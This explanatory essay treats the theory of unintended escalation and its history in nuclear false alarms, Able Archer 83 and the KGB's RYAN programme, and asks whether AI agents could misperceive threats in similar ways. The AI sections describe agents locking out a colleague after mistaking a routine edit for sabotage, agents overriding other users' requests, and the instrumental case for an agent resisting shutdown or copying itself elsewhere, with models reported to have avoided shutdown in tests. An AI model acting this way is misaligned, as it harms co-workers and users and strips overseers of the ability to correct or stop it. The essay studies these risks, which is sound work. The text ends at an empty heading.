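# Could AI systems misperceive threats and escalate the way militaries have?

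## Unintended escalation and AI agents: the basic ideas

Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict grows beyond what the people in it intended. Historians and political scientists have studied it mainly in governments and armed forces, where a misread military exercise or a faulty sensor can bring two sides close to a war that neither wants. Now that AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, some researchers ask whether these systems could make the same kind of mistake with people or each other.

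A commander who watches a rival's forces rehearse an attack may mistake the rehearsal for the real thing and put his own missiles on alert. Some historians think the Soviet military came dangerously close to such a mistake in November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. An AI agent, a program working through a long job on shared files, could make a similar mistake when it finds that a colleague has changed a file it was using. The change may be a routine edit made for some other purpose. If the agent treats it as sabotage, it may undo the edit and lock the colleague out, which gives the colleague a real grievance. Anthropic ran experiments, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which agents with conflicting orders for the same code did much the same to each other.

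### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A side can therefore escalate without knowing it if it crosses a threshold that only its opponent considers significant.

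Deliberate escalation means raising the level of a conflict on purpose, knowing that the other side will see it as a step up. In 1917, German leaders turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British war economy, even though they knew it might drive angry neutral states to join their enemies.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not expect the other to see as escalation, but the other does. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of South Korea and then advanced into the North. American officials considered the possibility that this would bring China into the war but dismissed it. According to the political scientist Robert Jervis's *War and Misperception* (1988), Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. The Chinese government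 had tried to signal that it would fight, but too subtly, and it did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Its intervention brought two more years of war. Scholars assumed for decades that the advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, had provoked it. Chinese records later suggested that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the old boundary between the two Koreas, far to the south. Since historians misplaced the threshold for so long, it is not so surprising that American officials missed it at the time.

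Accidental escalation is escalation that nobody in authority intended, caused by a fault, an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

The idea of inadvertent escalation owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). Posen argued that conventional fighting between nuclear-armed states could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if there was no accident and nobody wanted nuclear war. His leading example was a European war in which NATO attacked Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines. Each attack would have made ordinary military sense, but together they would have blinded Soviet early warning and gradually weakened the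 forces Moscow relied on for retaliation. Soviet leaders might then have used nuclear weapons because they feared they would soon be helpless. RAND later distinguished inadvertent escalation from deliberate and accidental escalation and examined how to prevent each.

Different kinds of escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a government that is weighing the costs of escalation against the gains, but not one that doesn't know it is close to crossing a line. That government needs to be told where the line is. Reliable equipment, clear orders, and well-trained crews help prevent accidents. These measures can conflict. Steps that deter a deliberate attack can make accidents more likely, and steps that build confidence between opponents can lead one to think the other is afraid to fight.

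Real episodes mix these types, as when the accidental bombing of London was followed by a deliberate raid on Berlin. RAND also notes a case that is hard to classify, in which a leader mistakenly believes an attack has happened and deliberately escalates in response. The agent that locks out its colleague belongs in this category, as do most of the cases that make people worry about misperception.

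*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, finds few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to doubt that a collision at sea would start a war by itself. It is a weaker reason to dismiss misperception, since misjudgement can lead leaders to authorise a war. Chinese leaders chose to enter the Korean War, for example, but the American misjudgement helped bring about that choice.

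### The security dilemma

Misjudgement does more harm because peaceful states often cannot make themselves safe without alarming others. In a security dilemma, what one side does to be safer makes the other less safe, so that both end up worse off. The political scientist John Herz and the historian Herbert Butterfield described this problem around 1950, and in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) worked out when it is severe and when it is mild.

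A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few ways to protect themselves that are so purely defensive. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade or colonies, whatever Britain intended. No authority above states could hold Britain to a promise not to do so. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) also gives some weight to the fact that a government that means well today cannot guarantee that it will mean well later.

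Jervis models the security dilemma with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them chases a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. If C means staying (cooperating) and D means chasing the rabbit (defecting), with a hunter's own choice listed first, every hunter ranks the outcomes CC, DC, DD, CD from best to worst. All of them prefer CC, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the rabbit. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, the order is DC, CC, DD, CD, so in a single round a player does better by defecting even if he trusts his partner.

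In the stag hunt, the worse it is to be deserted, the more confident a hunter must be that his partner will stay. Jervis only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers here are invented. Let CC be worth 4, DC 3, DD 2 and CD 1, and let *p* be the chance that the other hunter stays. Staying is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and chasing the rabbit is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so staying is the better choice if *p* is above 0.5. Now suppose that a deserted hunter will starve, and set CD at −17. Staying is then better only if *p* is above 0.95, even though the hunters rank the four outcomes as before.

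Vulnerability makes ambiguous signs dangerous. Jervis argues that a state that an enemy could easily destroy has reason to attack at the slightest provocation, while a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to find out what an odd troop movement meant. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the Channel and could let a troublemaker on the Continent show his intentions. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were clear.

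### Fear and greed

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two accounts of how conflicts arise. In the spiral model, two sides that want only security frighten each other into hostility. In the deterrence model, one side wants to take something, and the other's weakness encourages it. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, which means that two sides can fall into a spiral even if both act rationally.

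The spiral model prescribes reassurance for a frightened opponent, while the deterrence model prescribes firmness toward a greedy one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on the book, traces how each remedy fails when used on the wrong kind of opponent. A frightened opponent becomes more belligerent when threatened, and the threatener decides that the first threat was too mild and makes a bigger one. A greedy opponent who is given a concession infers that pressure works, asks for more, and then disbelieves a later warning that is serious.

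So it is important to know which kind of opponent one has. Jervis held that supporters of the two models disagree mostly about the other side's intentions, which behaviour alone seldom reveals, because the same hostile act can come from fear of loss or hope of gain. Even a long record of rising tension is weak evidence of which model applies. Hostility between the United States and Japan grew through the 1930s until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, which looks like a spiral. On Jervis's reading, though, the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States would fight rather than accept that dominance.

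Jervis thinks that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. People who know that they mean no harm expect others to know it too. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, once reasoned that the United States should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions. Against an aggressive Soviet Union it would need the weapons, and against a peaceful one it would only have wasted money. He left out the possibility that the weapons would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union.

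Reassurance has limits even when fear is the only problem. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but nothing either can offer will provide it. In the most extreme case, one side's mere existence threatens the other.

### Striking first

A side attacks pre-emptively because it believes the other is about to strike, and preventively because it expects the other to be stronger later and would rather fight now. Both pressures were present in July 1914. Once the crisis was severe, the belief that moving first would bring a major advantage pushed governments towards pre-emption. German leaders also thought their position was worsening and that they would soon be unable to win quickly. Jervis suspects that this could have led to a preventive war even without any pressure to pre-empt.

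Better information can stop a pre-emptive attack, because a leader who learns that a supposed sign of an imminent enemy attack was false can call off the strike. It doesn't help with a preventive attack, which depends on a forecast of relative power, because that forecast may already be accurate.

The temptation to pre-empt grows with first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack, reduces that temptation because a side that can still hit back doesn't need to rush. Nuclear strategists use the term strategic stability for a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects AI's effect on that stability to depend largely on second-strike capability, because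 states that trust their ability to retaliate will have less reason to hand risky decisions to machines for the sake of speed.

### AI agents and the reason to stay running

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by taking actions with tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. This cycle can continue for hours.

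An agent's overseers are the people and organisations that can monitor, correct, retrain or shut down the agent. They can stop it by ending its process or withdrawing the passwords and computing power it uses. When developers retrain an agent, they adjust the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, and the retrained system may pursue different goals from the original.

This leads to a well-known argument about self-preservation, meaning behaviour that keeps an agent running or keeps its goals unchanged, whatever the cause. Suppose an agent has the goal of moving a company's records to a new database. It will not finish if someone switches it off, and it will not try to if someone replaces its goal. An agent that can foresee either event and can act to prevent it therefore has a reason to do so. That reason comes from the goal of moving the records, and almost any other goal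 would provide the same reason. The agent does not need to fear death or wish to live, because staying on is only a means of getting the work done.

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) made the best-known versions of this instrumental argument. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein draws on both to argue that power, autonomy and resources help with nearly any goal, and that AI systems that gather them will come into conflict with people. He focuses on systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that can conflict with human ones, and can anticipate what other agents will do and plan around it. Much weaker systems would pose little risk. Strategic models of conflict would not apply to much stronger ones, just as they do not apply to a person who steps on an anthill.

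The instrumental argument gives an agent one reason to resist shutdown or change, but other reasons may weigh against it. The agent may have learned to accept correction, or the drawbacks of resisting may outweigh the value of the task. Models have acted to avoid shutdown or change in some tests, so the argument is not purely theoretical, but it does not show how strong this reason is in any actual system.

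An off switch could create a security dilemma between an AI agent and its overseers. The overseers keep the switch for safety, but it threatens whatever the agent is trying to do. If the agent copied itself to another machine to finish its work, it would give the overseers good reason for alarm, and they would be quicker to shut it down.

### Three relations that people run together

Discussions of AI and escalation tend to conflate AI that advises human commanders, AI agents that deal with each other, and AI agents that deal with their overseers. These cases involve different parties and can go wrong in different ways.

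When AI advises commanders, the parties to the conflict are still states, and disaster could follow even if the AI has no motive of its own. For example, a system might flag a suspected missile launch. Horowitz observes that its developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are few real ones, and that officers who trust it too much may stop looking for its errors, which researchers call automation bias.

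AI agents already meet each other in shared software projects. Anthropic finds that they work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and reply, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Some of these problems involve no hostility. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that required them to share something, such as a budget or a group order. In all four of its environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. Where agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped. Unlike states in a security dilemma, agents usually have somebody above them who can settle a dispute if that person notices it in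 time.

The mismatch is much greater between agents and overseers. Overseers can read an agent's messages, run copies of it in staged situations and retrain it, which no government can do to a rival. The instrumental argument applies most directly to this relationship. It is also the relationship that concerns Goldstein, who allows for anything from a single powerful system acting alone to a civil war within a state.

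Findings about how a model behaves in one relationship are weak evidence of how it will behave in another. A model that recommends a missile strike in a war game may behave quite differently when someone might shut it down, or when another agent has just overwritten its work.

There are three main positions on whether the comparison with militaries holds. Goldstein takes the structural position, arguing that wars come largely from the parties' situation, in which power shifts and neither side can trust the other's promises, so capable AI agents with their own goals will face the same pressures as states. Sceptics hold that the comparison fails because an AI agent need not want security or fear attack, and because its overseers can inspect and alter it in ways that no state can do to an enemy. The selective position is that military misperception involves several mechanisms, some of which,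 such as the hasty reading of an ambiguous signal, could carry over to AI agents that have no drive to protect themselves.

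## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early warning is a good case for studying how people interpret ambiguous signals, because officers had minutes to decide whether the numbers on a screen meant an attack, and governments have since released many of the records.

The American system of the late 1970s used two kinds of sensor. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. A fault or natural event that caused a false warning from the satellites was unlikely to cause one from the radars. The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bomber and missile forces, and to two military command centres, the main one in the Pentagon. These posts also received some data straight from the sensors, so their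 officers could check NORAD's analysis against it. They had little time to do this, because a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive and a missile from a submarine could take much less.

### How often the warnings were wrong

After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater published official figures in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Duty officers at the command posts held a conference call whenever sensor data needed explaining. They held 1,544 routine calls in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Another 78 calls in 1979 and 69 in early 1980 dealt with possible threats to North America, or about one every four days.

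Four times in those eighteen months, officers escalated to a threat assessment conference, which brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and could launch airborne command posts. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Real objects triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. In October 1979 a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile launch, and in March 1980 a missile from a Soviet training exercise briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. Faults inside the warning system triggered the other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980.

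*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress, lists a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. The nuclear weapons analyst Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed that month's events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), thinks the auditors were wrong. The true number of faults is unknown. NORAD staff told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

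### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The attack was a test scenario that had leaked into the live warning display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software that NORAD was using to test its computers, and engineers never managed to reproduce the failure. Newspapers had reported instead that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the display had all the signatures of an all-out attack. It also appeared at several command posts at once, so it did not look like a local fault.

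Other evidence contradicted the warning almost immediately. William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. Brown wrote that within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and that the radars had found no missiles from submarines. The officers rejected the warning in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight.

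By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account dates from much closer to the event, but he had a reputation to protect.

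Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the U.S. government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, considered the reply insulting. He told his colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by U.S. officials' complacency about them.

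### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a cheap chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began to fail and turned some of the zeros into twos.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff could see no sign of a launch. Two minutes after the first warning, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews switched off the engines but stayed on board. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards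 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

The officers had good reasons not to believe the warnings. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and looked normal, but this also meant that its staff could not see the false messages NORAD was sending out. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference 24 minutes after the first warning. According to Hart and Goldwater, the purpose was to end the incident with everyone informed. The conference also triggered automatic precautions, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already judged the data false.

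The best-known story about these alarms probably comes from that night. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he didn't wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call because that night's alarm began at 2:25 a.m.

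Three days later, NORAD tried to find the fault by setting up its computers as they had been on 3 June. The computers showed false missiles again. Engineers had installed a program to catch the error, but it didn't, and SAC's crews started their engines again. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". He worried, among other things, that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one.

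Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war and that starting the bombers' engines was prudent, since bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape a real attack. GAO's auditors were more worried, testifying in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Podvig is less worried about the engines than about how long it took to end an alarm that nobody believed. The officers had direct evidence that no attack was under way, yet they kept working through their checklists, which had no entry for a computer producing nonsensical data. He suspects that an AI-generated assessment would have been even harder to dismiss, because NORAD might not have known how the software had arrived at it.

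### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the glare of rocket motors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that received the reports. The false alarm came at a bad time. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and, as *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes, the United States was preparing to station new missiles in Europe.

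If the missiles were real, they would arrive in perhaps 20 minutes. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that he expected the Americans to open a nuclear war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But the radars would detect a missile only minutes after its launch, so he had to rely on his expectations and his distrust of the equipment.

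Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Horowitz writes that war could easily have followed if he had trusted the warning system. War may not have been that close, because the system passed the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and several layers of officers above Petrov would have assessed it too. Podvig said in an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on home soil before launching anything. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because he could not know what anxious leaders would do if he told them the attack was real.

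### January 1995: a research rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw something that climbed like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The Norwegian foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the message never reached the warning crew. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather.

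Russian planners had considered an attack that would begin with one nuclear explosion high above the country, which would blind their radars before the main force arrived. A single rocket on that path could therefore look like the start of an attack, although by Petrov's reasoning a single missile should have been reassuring.

President Boris Yeltsin reportedly had ten minutes to decide what to do. The operators tracked the rocket and found that it was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. Yeltsin announced that he had for the first time used his "black suitcase", which connects a Russian president to the nuclear command system.

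Russia Matters collects accounts that differ on how dangerous the event was and how far the alarm spread. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Another American writer believes that Yeltsin's generals advised him to launch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian foreign ministry official, agrees that the alarm reached the nuclear briefcase but says it reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. According to a history by the US military's European Command (EUCOM), submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation.

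Podvig rates the incident's danger "3 out of 10" and doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. They had a motive, since the war in Chechnya had embarrassed the Russian army and the scene reminded the West that Russia was still a nuclear power. The most frightening versions of the story rely on claims about what Yeltsin's advisers told him, which no transcript supports. The failure to pass on Norway's message is much better established.

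### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. Suppose too that relations are calm and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000.

Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would be real (99 of roughly 10,100), so an officer who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about 99% of the time.

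If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 in 100, ten million days would include 100,000 attacks. The system would detect 99,000 of them and give about 9,900 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 91% chance of an attack. An officer should therefore usually believe the alarm in a crisis, even though the equipment and the picture on the screen have not changed.

This is reasonable if the danger has risen. But the 1 in 100 figure is an estimate, and frightened people can get it wrong. If leaders have convinced themselves that an attack is likely when nobody is planning one, the same calculation will make them 91% confident that a false alarm is real, and doing the later steps carefully won't reveal the mistake.

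A second sensor that works in a different way can help a great deal. Suppose it would show nothing in 5% of attacks and on 99.9% of days without one. If it shows nothing after the alarm in a crisis, that leaves 4,950 of the 99,000 real alarms and about 9,890 of the false ones, so the chance of an attack falls from 91% to about 33%. In calm times, the same reading would reduce the chance from 1% to about 1 in 2,000.

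Making the first sensor more sensitive would help very little by comparison. If it detected every attack instead of 99% of them, the crisis figure would rise from 90.9% to 91.0%. Greater sensitivity also usually causes more false alarms, because a satellite that reacts to fainter heat will react to more things that are not missiles. If the sensor detected every attack but produced ten times as many false alarms, an alarm in a crisis would mean only about a 50% chance of an attack.

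The second sensor has to be independent, though. In November 1979 several command posts saw the same attack, which seemed to confirm it, but all their screens were showing data from one computer. A copy of the same data adds no evidence, so it would leave the 91% unchanged. The satellites and radars did provide independent evidence, because the test scenario had not affected them. After June 1980, SAC changed its rules so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews.

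A sensor's silence is also weaker evidence against an attack if the sensor might stay silent during one. A blank radar screen one minute after a suspected launch is almost no evidence either way, because a missile would still be below the horizon. In 1995 the Russians had to consider an attack designed to blind their radars. If the second sensor would stay silent in half of all attacks instead of 5%, its silence would lower the probability of an attack only from 91% to about 83%.

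Even 33% would be a terrible number for a president with a few minutes to decide, especially one who doubted the country's second-strike capability.

### Did the safeguards work?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for the causes of these alarms in the organisations that ran the system. He treated the American alarms as "normal accidents", which complex systems eventually produce because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, defense officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for faults in the design of the command system, and this made them slow to learn and let them believe the system was foolproof.

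Much in the record supports him. The messages that caused the June alarms were meant to make the system more reliable by showing that the lines worked. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests and been refused for lack of funds. The government later spent $16 million on a separate test site.

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that it could not happen again, because under a new rule nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two cases in March 1980 in which test data was mistaken for real data. On 5 March a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. A week later NORAD's commander wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November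 alarm. The chip failed in May, and in 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

Officials countered, with some reason, that the safeguards had worked every time. Brown told Carter that the system corrected its errors before they could cascade dangerously. Hart and Goldwater argued that people had correctly rejected the false information machines produced, and that even after bombers started their engines, senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before a nuclear attack. Even the March errors partly support this view. On 6 March everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test, so they recognised the mistake at once and no forces reacted.

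Sagan attributed the safe outcome to favorable circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if relations had been in serious crisis, American commanders might have sent up the bombers or done something worse. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches of March 1980 caused a threat assessment conference by themselves. If they had happened during the June failure, the satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed false ones.

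On balance, the record shows that the American safeguards were good at catching false alarms in peacetime when the sensors showed nothing. It is much weaker evidence of how they would have performed in a crisis when the sensors gave mixed signals. Petrov came closer to that situation than anyone in the American cases, but he served in the Soviet military.

In the autumn of 1979, American planners had recently added an option to launch land-based missiles while an attack was still on its way. According to the National Security Archive, Odom argued against it because the warning systems were "just not good enough". The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair later argued that the option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened.

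A false alarm could also cause inadvertent escalation by alarming the other side. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American crews going on alert and put their own forces on alert too. An unnamed defense official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Podvig thinks that the assumptions behind a warning system matter more than its technology. If its designers believe that an attack could come at any minute, that belief shapes both the checklists and the judgement meant to correct them. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had rejected the warnings of 3 June. They wondered whether the officers could have handled a real attack if an enemy had first fed false data into the system. The question was sensible, but officers trained to consider that possibility might mistake a broken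 chip for the start of an attack.

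## Able Archer 83 and the Soviet search for signs of attack

Six weeks after Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite alarm in September 1983, NATO held its annual exercise Able Archer. NATO headquarters across Western Europe sent each other messages about nuclear strikes, and American aircraft rolled out of their hangars with what looked like warheads. Petrov's alarm had been a machine's error, but now Soviet officers had to interpret real activity. Soviet intelligence knew that an exercise was due, so the difficulty was to tell whether this one was only an exercise.

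### Why Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack

The men who commanded the Soviet forces in 1983 had come of age in the Second World War and remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. They also had practical reasons to fear a first strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), describes forces that such an attack could have crippled. No Soviet bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and more than 80% of the missile submarines were normally in port. Probably only three political leaders could authorise a launch, and after a surprise attack they would have had about ten minutes to decide. One of them was the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, whose kidneys failed in September 1983.

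New radars and satellites had recently given Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II, which the United States planned to station in West Germany from late 1983, would cut the warning of a first strike to about eight minutes. PFIAB notes that the missile's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. The deployment was NATO's response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles.

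Meanwhile, the American navy was probing Soviet defences. Its warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace before turning back at the last minute. The National Security Archive (2018) quotes a declassified American intelligence history: "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." In April and May 1983, 40 American ships rehearsed all-out war in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any further aircraft that crossed into Soviet territory.

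On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German allies that the Soviet side had been "absolutely convinced" it was a spy plane. Simon Miles's historical study *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) quotes him from East German files. According to press reports that PFIAB cites, Soviet officials then concluded that Washington had engineered the incident to ensure that the new missiles went to Europe.

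### Operation RYAN

In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Agents abroad watched for signs that the West was preparing to strike, and a computer in Moscow compared the strength of the two superpowers. Accounts of RYAN often merge these two activities.

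In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent standing orders to its stations in NATO countries. *Countdown to declassification* (Jones, 2013) counts seven immediate tasks and thirteen for later. Agents were to find out where leaders would shelter, watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, and estimate how much blood was in the blood banks. Headquarters expected seven to ten days between a preliminary decision and the strike. It also expected the West to hide its preparations "under the guise of maneuvers, training", so learning that an activity was part of an exercise could no longer rule out preparations for an attack.

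Some of the tasks were sensible, since unusual activity at a missile depot might well precede an attack. A blood drive is almost no evidence of one, because hospitals need blood in peacetime too. A sign is informative only if it appears more often before a war than at other times, and a long list of weak signs can mislead anyone who doesn't know how many to expect in peacetime. Suppose an agency watches for 292 signs, and each has a 2% chance of appearing in any peaceful fortnight, independently of the others. About six will appear in an average fortnight, and a fortnight with none will occur about once in fourteen years.

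The orders required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new. This was a good rule because a steady run of uneventful reports is evidence of peace, but the London station often failed to send them, and headquarters praised alarming ones. An officer at the London station reported a local campaign for blood donors, and in March 1984 Moscow singled the report out as especially interesting. The same month, the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it to Moscow as "of strategic importance". KGB field reports normally left out their specific sources, so Moscow could not easily tell that the information came from the British press.

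None of the London officers who worked on RYAN's political reporting believed that an attack was close, but they still sent the reports. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. PFIAB describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. The London examples are good evidence of how a search like this goes wrong, but they date from four months after Able Archer, so they are much weaker evidence of what anyone in Moscow believed in November 1983.

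The computer model, by contrast, gave the combined economic, military and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable, but thought anything below 40 would leave the country dangerously inferior. In 1984 the score was 45. The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. The model estimated only relative strength, so better data would have made the score more accurate without testing that assumption. A falling score could also tempt a government into a preventive attack.

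PFIAB repeats a claim, whose source is still secret, that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of its score falling below 40. But PFIAB found no sign that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had made plans based on the score, and could not determine how much the model influenced Soviet leaders.

The entrepreneur Steve Blank, in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, tells the popular version of the story as a warning about military AI. He describes RYAN as a program that weighed 40,000 factors, including 292 indicators reported by spies, and that by 1983 put Soviet power at 45% of American power. Each number has a documentary basis, but Blank merges two separate lists and includes material from after the exercise. The 40,000 elements were the database of the strength model, and PFIAB had never seen the individual entries. The 292 indicators were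 the list of warning signs for agents. The Wilson Center Digital Archive dates the KGB's catalogue of these signs to 26 November 1984, a year after the exercise, and Miles finds that the list was not final until 1986. The score of 45 is also from 1984. In November 1983, agents were working from the twenty tasks they had received in February.

### What NATO rehearsed

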